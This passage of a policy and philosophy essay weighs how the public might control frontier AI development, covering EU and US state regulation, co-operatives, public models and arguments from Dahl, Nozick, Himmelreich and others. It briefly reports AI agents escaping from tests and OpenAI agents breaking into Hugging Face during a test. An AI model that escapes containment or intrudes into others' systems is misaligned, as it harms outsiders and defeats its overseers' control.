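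So far the Commission has only requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

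On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaign groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others call on the EU to use all its powers and to verify what developers declare about themselves. Even with the power to withdraw a model, a regulator needs a way to find out what is wrong with it.

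The act gives the Commission some say in production decisions about safeguards and release in Europe. It doesn't let the Commission choose how large the next model should be or what it should be for. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it in America and use it to build the next one. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Europeans can hold the Commission to account through the European Parliament, which they elect. The Parliament approves the Commission and can dismiss it by a two-thirds majority, though it has never done so. Votes don't count equally, since a Maltese member represents about 90,000 people and a German member almost ten times as many. Ordinary citizens also can't easily start a case. According to Mondaq, the AI Act gives businesses that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain about it, but this would not help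 a novelist who objects to the model's training data.

The EU can give individuals more power than this. On 2 December it began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach or go to court. The ban also limits what companies may build or sell, so a developer can't comply by publishing a report.

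### What American states require

No comprehensive federal law covers frontier AI, so three states have written their own.

| State | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Who enforces them | How voters can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney General | Elect another |
| New York | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | File disclosures; publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Mainly a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Elect another governor, who appoints the department's head |
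| Illinois | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; pay for an annual independent audit | Attorney General | Elect another |

California was the first state to require standard disclosures of this kind by law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Two other California laws took effect on the same day. One requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative models. The other sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator, so they don't have to persuade an official to act for them.

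Illinois added the audits, which apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors check whether a company has met its own standards. A company that promises two weeks of testing and does two weeks will pass, while one that promises three months and stops after two months will fail. The law firm Akerman compares the approach with securities law, because the state makes companies disclose the facts and leaves the public to judge them. Illinois officials get no power to decide which models are good or bad.

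The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. But a company about to sell shares or seeking hospitals as customers may fear a bad audit much more than the fine. Disclosure also gives employees, journalists and legislators something specific to object to. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so developers are unlikely to leave to avoid the rules.

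These laws take very few decisions away from developers. A developer must write down its safety plans and follow them, but it still chooses how big the model will be and when to release it. In Pettit's terms, the duties no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, though much of what they require still does.

Congress may go further. As introduced in the House in July, the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and stop states from adding certain duties of their own. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would cover a model's development as well as its release, though still only by making the developer reveal what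 it is doing. A business leaders' group has asked for a stronger measure that would let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

The Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. No company can take away this influence by changing its terms of service, but it is fairly imprecise. A voter who wanted slower development and one who only wanted no data centre near her house could have chosen the same candidate, and the winner can't be sure what either of them wanted. To pass a law, the new Congress will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

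### The White House accord

Trump's own approach relies on the companies. The accord he signed with six technology executives on 29 September commits their companies to four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists these as technical controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

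An accord like this may improve safety, since a board that has to read an auditor's report will find it harder to ignore a problem. But it gives nobody outside the company the power to make decisions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. If an auditor finds that a model attacks other people's computers and the board releases it anyway, the accord gives the public no remedy.

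Like the accord, the Illinois law lets a company choose its auditor and measures the company against its own promises. But a developer can't withdraw from the law, and a public official can penalise it for skipping the audit. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

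### When the state is not the public

A law can take a decision away from a company without giving it to citizens. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want and have it run for their benefit, a problem now called regulatory capture. Officials can also use their powers in ways that voters never approved and cannot see.

The history of New York's law looks a little like capture. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have fined them up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to remove the ban, which would have been the state's only power to stop a model, and to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls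 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable complaint about a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but more precise wording might have resolved it.

Illinois legislators changed the audit provisions of an AI bill after hearing from Anthropic, among others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also heard from Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safety rules, and from the state's emergency agency. Anthropic's involvement isn't proof of regulatory capture, because the company knows things about audits that legislators need to know. But another amendment made clear that private citizens could not sue, and the people who lost that possibility did not take part in the discussions in the same way.

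Technology companies do not fully control American lawmaking on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year even though a technology trade group asked him to veto it. Companies seem to have more influence over the details of a bill than over whether it passes, but whether a law can stop anything depends on those details.

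Companies also had some success with the president. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of early access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he delayed signing after the industry objected, and that the final order asks for 30 days.

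The order also illustrates executive discretion, because the framework for these reviews was confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump to publish it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of a model's most dangerous weaknesses would help criminals. But a voter who can't read the rules for the reviews can't judge whether officials are protecting her or favouring a company.

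In November Trump intervened in the management of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November the board had reinstated him, after Trump and his vice-president pressed the directors. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate. An elected president influenced who runs one of the most important companies in AI, but no law gave the public a part in the decision or required him to explain it, and the public learned of it from the news.

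Pettit would put officials in such cases under controls of their own, such as published reasons, independent courts and elections they can lose. The EU comes closer to this than the White House does, because its powers have written limits and a court can review its fines. But a company has a clear way to challenge a fine in court, while a citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient has very little recourse.

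### Farmers who built their own power lines

Members of a co-operative own the business that supplies them, so they don't need an official to act on their behalf. The largest experiment in co-operative ownership of an advanced technology took place in the rural United States.

In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private power companies saw little profit in serving farms, because a mile of line might reach dozens of customers in a town but perhaps three in the country. A company would often connect a farmer only if he paid for the line, which could cost $2,000 a mile, more than most farms earned in a year.

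President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Its officials first expected power companies to do most of the borrowing, but the companies showed little interest in the poorer districts, and farmers' groups applied instead. In 1936 Congress made the agency permanent and told it to give preference to public bodies and co-operatives.

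A co-operative usually began with a few farmers going door to door to sign up their neighbours, typically for $5 each. They mapped the households that wanted electricity and worked out whether the monthly bills could repay a loan. The REA then lent them the money and supplied plans for simple, standard lines, which brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. The members elected a board from among themselves, which hired a manager. Some private companies retaliated by running "spite lines" to the most profitable farms, which left the co-operative with the customers who cost most to reach.

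By 1945 nearly half of American farms had electricity, and by the mid-1950s more than nine in ten did. Private companies connected many of them, partly because they now had competition. About 900 electric co-operatives still serve some 42 million people.

Each member has one vote, however much electricity she buys. A dairy with a monthly bill of $3,000 has the same vote as a widow who pays $60. In the AI service of 1,000 customers described earlier, five firms provided 92% of the revenue. If that service were a co-operative of all its customers, those firms would have 0.5% of the votes. The board sets prices, plans new lines and decides what to do with any surplus, and the members can replace it. Members have formally equal influence, which doesn't depend on the manager's goodwill.

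Most members don't vote in board elections. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group that favours local ownership, reported in 2016 that turnout was below 10% at more than 70% of the co-operatives. In a co-operative of 20,000 members with a turnout of 8%, 801 votes are enough to win a seat. Many members may be content because their electricity is reliable and their bills are tolerable. Others don't know that they are part-owners. Some co-operatives have also discouraged voting by holding it at a distant meeting or offering only one candidate.

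Members of a co-operative can use their votes to change how it is run, even after neglecting them. In 2007 members of Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, the largest electric co-operative in the country, sued over how its board ran the business and chose its own successors. The next year they had contested elections, and the reformed board opened its meetings and records to members. ChatGPT's users could not have done this because they had no vote.

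Members of a co-operative may also own less of production than they think. Many local co-operatives buy their electricity under decades-long contracts from a larger co-operative that owns the power stations. Tri-State, a supplier in the western United States, long required its member co-operatives to buy at least 95% of their electricity from it, so a local board elected by people who wanted solar power could do little to provide it. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico paid $37 million to leave Tri-State in 2016.

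A co-operative of AI users would probably face the same limit. Its members could elect a board, set prices, keep their conversations private and choose which model to use. But if they rented a frontier model from OpenAI, or downloaded one from Moonshot, that company would still have decided how the model was made. To build their own for $3 billion, the invented cost used earlier, 10 million members would have to pay $300 each. Unlike a power line, which lasts for decades, a model goes out of date within a year, so they would soon have to pay again. The farmers also had government credit, which no group of AI users has.

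### Models built with public money

Some governments have paid for AI models directly. An early example was BLOOM, a 2022 model built by volunteers, and universities and public institutes have since built others.

| Model | Parameters | Cost | Performance when released | Who decided what to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | A French computing grant worth about €3 million | Well behind OpenAI's best | Volunteer researchers, within the limits of the grant |
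| Apertus (2025) | 8 billion and 70 billion | About 6 million chip-hours for the larger version | Roughly level with Meta's Llama models of 2024 | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre |
| Latam-GPT (2026) | 70 billion | A reported $550,000 | Built on Llama 3.1, from 2024 | A Chilean research centre and dozens of partner institutions |

BLOOM's volunteers split into working groups, and speakers of a language helped choose the texts the model would learn it from. This gave them control over data decisions that no company has opened up in its consultations. The budget was still out of their hands, and they had only 384 chips on the French supercomputer for less than four months, which largely determined how big the model could be.

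Apertus shows what a public developer can do differently. Its researchers published the data, the training code and intermediate versions of the model as well as the final weights. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies would support. They also left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages had been collected before the owners asked. A novelist could therefore keep her own website out of the training data, but quotations from her book on other people's websites might still be included.

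Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged for older chips, the computing would have cost about $12 million, so a small country can afford to train a model on this scale. But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many as Apertus took.

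Swiss voters did not vote on whether to build Apertus, and they control it only indirectly. They elect a parliament, which funds the universities and elects the government. The government appoints the board that supervises the universities, and the researchers decide almost everything else. Voters share this control equally and the researchers can't abolish it, but a vote affects decisions such as the choice of training data only very indirectly. Public ownership doesn't always give voters even this much control. The government of Abu Dhabi, headed by a hereditary ruler, owns the institute that makes the Falcon models. Falcon's weights are free to download, but the emirate's residents can't vote out the people who decide how to build it.

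Latam-GPT depends on a foreign company as well. Its developers saved a great deal by starting from weights that Meta had released for free and training them further on Latin American material. Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, is not available for further training in this way.

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Vance-Law and Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), is a broader survey of such projects, based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier, and that working systems exist everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. Because the publisher promotes decentralisation, these exceptions are more telling than the hopeful findings. Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training are also where companies decide how capable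 the next generation of AI will be.

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, also favour public involvement but see a similar limit to it. They think no community-based process can realistically overcome the cost of training the largest models, and they concentrate on systems that people build on top of those models, where a school or a farm can have a real say.

Governments are richer than communities, and several could jointly fund a frontier model on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which costs its member states well over a billion dollars a year. The public owners would control that model but not OpenAI's, although a good public alternative would make it easier for people to stop using OpenAI's. The owners might also feel the same pressure to keep up as other developers, and a government that had spent billions on a model might be reluctant to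 let a regulator delay it.

### A share of the profits

Countries that can't or won't build AI could still ask for a share of the profits. One way to share them is a windfall clause, a company's pledge to give away part of any very large profits. The company might owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1 trillion, or about 1% of the world's economic output. If it then paid out $100 billion, split equally among 8 billion people, each person would get $12.50.

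Such a payment changes only one production decision, who gets the profits, and only once, when the company signs. The recipients can't use their $12.50 to ask for different training data or a later release. They may even come to oppose caution, because if a slower pace reduces profits, it also reduces their cheques.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund in which the state invests part of its oil revenue. The dividend doesn't entitle residents to decide where companies drill. They can vote on oil policy because they are citizens, and they would keep that vote if they gave up the dividend. The state can also reduce the payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017.

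A public wealth fund can gain some control over companies by buying shares that carry votes. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of company meetings, under rules that its finance ministry sets and its parliament oversees. But the fund's managers cast the votes, and founders' special shares can leave those votes with almost no effect. A government that bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have just under 5% of the votes on general matters, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

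### Workers who proposed what to make

People who build a technology often have ideas about other uses for it. In the mid-1970s Lucas Aerospace, a British company that relied heavily on military orders, was cutting jobs. Shop stewards (workplace union representatives) from its factories had formed a joint committee, and in 1974 they asked Tony Benn, the industry secretary, for help. He suggested they draw up their own plan for the company.

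They wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas and got almost no useful replies. So they sent a questionnaire to their own members, asking what skills and machines each factory had and what it could make that people needed. By January 1976 they had a six-volume plan with about 150 products, including heat pumps, cheaper equipment for kidney patients, a hybrid car engine, and a bus that could run on roads and rails. The plan also proposed ways of working that would use people's skills instead of replacing them.

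The stewards had treated production as a series of choices, and some of the products they proposed now look farsighted. The company refused to negotiate over the plan and said it would keep to its existing business. The Labour government was sympathetic but didn't force the company to negotiate, and the national unions gave only lukewarm support. With some outside help, workers built a few prototypes, including the bus. The workers' influence was well informed and shared fairly equally among them, but it didn't meet Pettit's condition that influence must work.

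In the same year West Germany gave employees a formal share in such decisions. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employees' representatives must hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. If a vote is tied twice, the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, has an extra vote. Employees therefore can't force through a Lucas Plan against united shareholders, but managers must at least discuss it with the employees' representatives who help appoint them.

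AI developers' staff have more bargaining power than the Lucas workers did, since few people can replace them. A German-style law would make some of that power a legal right. It would not cover the contractors abroad who label data and rate answers unless it counted them as employees, and it would leave out almost everyone who uses the models. The Lucas stewards tried to consider kidney patients as well as their own jobs, but the patients had no vote on the plan.

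## Whether the public should control how AI is built

Kidney patients had no vote on the Lucas Plan, but it isn't obvious that they should have had one. People can lack control over something without having a right to control it. Readers have no say in how a novelist ends her book, for example, and nobody thinks she wrongs them by deciding it herself. So even if a billion people use AI without controlling how companies make it, we need a further argument to show that they should have that control.

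### Three arguments for a public say

The simplest argument for public control is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. If a factory's owners want to dump waste into a river, the people living downstream seem to deserve a say, even if they live in another country. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosopher Ting-an Lin applies the principle to AI and concludes that almost everyone should have some power over it. She treats this as an aspiration, because involving everyone would be extremely difficult.

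The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article that the principle reaches further than it first appears. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a translation model that would put translators in Peru out of work. If it shelves the model, nothing happens to the translators, so on a strict reading they had no claim to a say in the decision. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for most important decisions is nearly everybody in the world.

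Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, started from a smaller group, the people who have to obey a decision. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) he argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing companies. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some associations make decisions that their members have to obey.
2. Only the people who have to obey such decisions should make them.
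3. Every member's interests deserve equal weight, and no member is so much wiser than the rest that the others should simply hand over the decisions to him.
4. So the members have a right to govern the association democratically.

Dahl thought a company fits this description as well as a town does, because managers give orders and can dismiss people who ignore them. He replied to the objection that employees can always quit by arguing that citizens can also move away, and that leaving a job may be harder than leaving a town.

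But Dahl counts a company's employees as its members. His argument would give each OpenAI employee a vote but exclude users, since they don't take orders from the company. He expected markets and an elected government to restrain worker-run companies. His argument therefore gives little support to public control unless a developer's decisions bind outsiders in some other way.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base their case for public participation on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination. Young held that people live under domination if others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". The paper's main example is the software that runs search engines and social media feeds. It shapes what millions of people read and how they deal with one another, it is very hard to avoid, and those people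 have no comparable power over the company that designs it. Wielinga and Buijsman want an argument that doesn't depend on results, because the common one, that public participation would produce better AI, would fail if a panel of experts did better still.

Young's idea of domination differs slightly from Pettit's because she counts the effects of institutions as well as one person's power to interfere with another, but both would object to the kindly master. On either view, the public could have a claim to control how AI is built even if its control made AI no better.

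Wielinga and Buijsman also cite experiments on what people consider fair. In one, by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among a group. People didn't think the algorithm fairer when it was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. This suggests that people value having a say as well as getting a good result. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, it may also mean that the participants tried the alternatives and found nothing better. A study of what people consider fair also can't establish what they have a right to.

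They conclude that people need a voice and that decision-makers should be benevolent, meaning willing to take people's needs seriously. Benevolence would not satisfy Pettit, because it is just goodwill. Young's demand for reciprocal power is the stronger part of their case.

### Nozick's suitors

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, thought the all-affected principle was false. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice may affect each of them more than any election will, but nobody would suggest that all five vote on whom she marries. He also considered an orchestra whose success depends on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini. If Toscanini retires, the musicians may have to take worse jobs, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on his retirement.

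The users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o were in a similar position to the musicians. However much they depended on the model, that doesn't seem to give them a right to make OpenAI run it forever. Nozick's examples refute the principle in its simplest form. Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle a person to a vote, because somebody else may already have the right to make it.

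The examples give less support to a developer that wants to release a dangerous model. We agree about the marriage because the woman's life is hers, but the dispute is about whether a company has a similar right to build whatever it likes. Companies also owe much of their power to laws the public can change, such as the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested if the business fails.

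A rejected suitor's complaint also differs from that of someone whose medical records leak, because the suitor had no right to the marriage, while the patient had a right to privacy. Nozick cared a great deal about rights like the patient's. He even allowed that a community may ban an activity because it is too risky, as long as it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. His example was a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive.

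Nozick could still say that a right not to be harmed is different from a right to help run the company. My right to object when my neighbour stores dynamite doesn't give me a vote on the colour of his shed. But almost everything we do puts someone at a little risk, and individual rights don't determine how much risk is too much. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The developer has an interest in setting the limit high, which is a good reason for the people at risk to set it together.

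### Scale, risk and refusal

To justify much more public control than ordinary products get, frontier AI would need to differ from them in more than its enormous number of users. The Japanese company YKK makes a large share of the world's zips, but nobody demands a vote on their design, and a broken zip causes its owner only annoyance and a small expense.

The risk to outsiders is a much better reason. Suppose a developer with 8,000 employees trains a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, but the employees make up only a millionth of the population. They and the shareholders would get most of the profit, while other people would bear nearly all the risk. These figures are invented, and real estimates vary enormously. But smaller harms to outsiders have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke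 into Hugging Face during a test that nobody there had agreed to take part in.

AI can also be hard to refuse. A woman can close her ChatGPT account, but she can't stop an employer from using AI to reject her application or a bank from using it to set her credit limit. Many such systems are much simpler than a frontier model, though, and her complaint about her treatment is at least partly with the employer or bank that chose to use them.

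Like frontier AI, aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors can injure people who had no part in the decision to make them, and democracies control all three more strictly than they control zips. The comparison supports public authority over how dangerous a model may be and when a company may release it, but it gives much less support to a public vote on a chatbot's personality.

### Himmelreich's five objections

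In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment.

Himmelreich first denies that AI needs democratic legitimacy of its own. In his view, people can demand legitimacy from something that coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation, as a state does, and an AI system does none of these things by itself. If a judge keeps a man in prison because of a computer's risk score, the court is coercing him, and the court already answers to the law. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks could not pervade people's lives without their algorithms. Another reply is that developers are institutions, even if their models are not. In *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) argues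 that a small group holds the power, wealth and information while the risks spread widely, which creates a "democratic legitimacy deficit". Himmelreich's point about the court is sensible, but it doesn't cover a developer whose agents attack a stranger's computers, since no other institution ordered the attack.

His next objection is that new forms of public control would be redundant, because democracies already have legislatures, courts and regulators. He thinks these should make the broad decisions, such as what standards a product must meet, and leave the detailed ones, such as which data to use, to experts and businesses. Wielinga and Buijsman answer with the example of a law that requires AI-generated text and pictures to carry a watermark. A parliament that passes this law has not decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. Even a good law leaves many important choices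 to the company. Some decisions are also hard to class as broad or detailed. The choice of training data may seem like a technical detail, but it matters to a novelist whose books are included. Ovadya and colleagues add that AI changes quickly and has a great many uses, and that companies can move to places with weaker rules. These are good reasons to think existing institutions fall short, although the remedy might be to strengthen them rather than to create new ones.

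Participation also takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this makes it unjust. The people whom AI is most likely to harm often lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, so a process open to all may mostly attract people who are already comfortable. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing participants by lot and paying them. A panel of 150 people meeting for 12 days at $200 a day would cost $360,000 in wages, which a large developer could easily afford. But pay would not help someone who is too ill to attend. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this and suggest finding other ways to represent such people. They also recommend focusing on who governs an AI system rather than on its design, because asking poor people to help improve a company's product can amount to using their work for somebody else's benefit. A piece in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine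 about technology and democracy, responds more impatiently that people often use complaints about cost and slowness to sideline what real democratic power would require.

The fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own. A panel of chatbot users might ask for faster answers without thinking about the people abroad who label the training data. This is quite plausible, but experts can be just as short-sighted. Lin recalls that Apple launched what it described as a comprehensive health-tracking app with no way to record menstrual cycles. A few more women on the team would probably have noticed the omission. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) also distinguish the claim that democratic methods produce better results from the claim that they prevent illegitimate authority. Even if experts did judge better on average, that would answer only the first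 claim.

Himmelreich's last objection is the most serious. Many people want to democratise AI because it has treated some groups unfairly, but he argues that democracy is the wrong remedy. As Lin explains, he mostly has in mind forms of democracy in which people compete for votes or add up their preferences. A fair vote can still produce an unfair result, for example if the majority is happy with a hiring system that turns away a minority. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough, and say that a process should give effective representation to groups that face oppression. They expect such a process to make AI fairer, though they offer no direct evidence. They also point out that the objection is about outcomes, so it can't refute an argument that people should have a say whatever the outcome.

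Himmelreich wants to make government agencies that decide on the public's behalf more democratic, and says the real question is how to democratise AI. A regulator that answers to an elected parliament and has the power to stop a release could fully satisfy him. His objections therefore count against putting many decisions to panels and votes, but hardly against public control through law.

### Whether the public is up to it

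Two other common objections are that voters decide badly and that control is impossible. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratisation that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, and warn only against abandoning it prematurely.

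In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann accepts that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and sometimes ignore experts. She replies that control by company boards and a technical elite is worse, and that the faults of democratic institutions are a reason to repair them. She also rejects the idea that a company shares democratic values simply because it operates in a democracy. Her reply convincingly warns against comparing real voters with idealized directors, but she doesn't show that boards always decide worse. OpenAI's safety staff may well have judged GPT-6.1 Astra better than voters in a referendum would have, since the staff had seen the tests.

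On the second objection, Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* calls it "illusory" to democratise large language models, because designing and producing them takes so much technical work, organisation and energy. The paper compares this kind of AI to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can operate. The experience of public and co-operative projects suggests that few communities can train their own frontier model. But people can control something they can't operate. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, already finished at Zwentendorf. Hardly any of the voters could have run a reactor, but about 50.5% voted against starting it up, and the station has never opened.

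The Austrian state could enforce the result. The public has no such power over a developer in another country, and Zimmermann's warning that fatalism can be self-fulfilling does not solve this problem. She thinks journalists and activists can change what seems politically possible by exposing deals between governments and technology companies before officials sign them. That would help most where an official still needs the public's approval.

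### When wider participation leaves injustice in place

Lin is more sympathetic to democratisation than Himmelreich, but she doubts that it always makes society more just. She examines the democratisation of AI use, development and governance separately, and finds that each can help people with little power or leave them no better off.

An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease has brought screening to patients in India, which has far too few eye doctors. Wider use is good for people who would otherwise go blind. But many American hospitals used an algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm used past spending on patients to measure their need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses. Each hospital that adopted the algorithm spread the same mistake to more patients.

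Letting more people build AI has a similar limitation. Suppose 50 companies build tools for sorting job applications from the same free model. If that model marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, a woman who took five years off to look after her children may get 50 rejections because of it. There would be very little choice despite the number of developers. Consulting the public may not help much either if a company doesn't have to act on what people say.

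Lin calls the misuse of the word "democratisation" "democracy washing". A company that uses the word for cheaper access, shared code and a public consultation can make all three sound admirable and discourage people from looking at the details. Lin would still let people use it for all three, provided they say which they mean and examine how it affects the balance of power, whereas Seger and colleagues would reserve it for governance. Her approach is more generous to companies, but it relies on them to be careful with a word that makes them look good.

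### Other people's chatbots

The American writer Andy Masley worries instead that the public might gain too much control over what other people use. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he distinguishes "pluralist" democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, from "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on everything that gets built, they will probably reject the mosque.

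He then considers a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest don't care about. A simple vote would abolish it, which seems wrong to him. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, so the example is plausible. When opponents of data centres say that "no one is asking for this", he thinks they are treating those users as if they didn't count.

Constitutions exist partly to deal with this problem. In the United States, the First Amendment protects religious freedom, and a federal law passed in 2000 limits how far local planning rules may burden a place of worship. The Muslims in Masley's town could sue the council and would have a good chance of winning. A constitution could protect chatbot users similarly by letting a majority restrict a product only if it seriously harms other people, not because the majority finds it vulgar.

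This answers a large part of Masley's worry but leaves two gaps. Constitutions protect a few important liberties, and using a particular chatbot is unlikely to be among them. A majority could also evade the rule by exaggerating the harm. Masley thinks this is already happening with data centres, which he believes do no more harm to their neighbours than other industries do. Whether or not he is right, courts would have to ask for evidence and would sometimes decide wrongly.

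He also objects to proposals that a model's values should match the majority's. He cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and he is glad that the leading models don't reflect this. He suspects that many people who call for democratic AI would dislike the result. In 2019 Google set up an outside board on AI ethics and abandoned it in little more than a week. Many people, including Google employees, had objected to one member, the head of a conservative research institute, because of her views on gay and transgender people. Sharing power with the public would mean sharing it with many people who agree with her.

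But Masley accepts that citizens may demand a say over the dangers of AI and the concentration of power in the companies that build it. He compares this with their right to decide whether their neighbours may have nuclear weapons. These issues differ from the design of chatbots mainly because people can have different chatbots but have to share many of the risks.

| Decision | Can different people have different outcomes? | Can someone who objects avoid the outcome? |
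|---|---|---|
| How warm a chatbot's manner is | Yes | Yes, by using another |
| How it describes Jefferson Davis | Yes | For herself, but not in what her neighbours read |
| Where to put a data centre | No | Only by moving |
| Whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking | No | No |
| How fast the industry develops more capable models | No | No |

People have little reason to vote on a chatbot's manner when each of them can choose her own. But if only a few companies supply all the models, those companies can impose the same values on everyone, just as a majority can. Masley's argument therefore also supports having many developers, or at least letting people change how a model behaves.

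Some decisions about what a model says are also decisions about risk. If a chatbot explains how to make a virus more contagious, the user may be satisfied with the answer, but other people may die as a result. The public has a much stronger claim to forbid that answer than to correct the chatbot's account of history.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that may help criminals attack hospitals. A quarter of the public wants it at once, half would rather wait six months for independent tests, and the rest have no opinion. If the larger group gets its way, the eager users keep the chatbots they have and wait for a better one. If the company releases the model at once, everyone else has to live with a danger they can't decline. This difference is a good reason to let the larger group impose the delay. The reason is weaker if the tests are a pretext for never releasing the model, or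 if the model would also help doctors save patients who can't wait six months.
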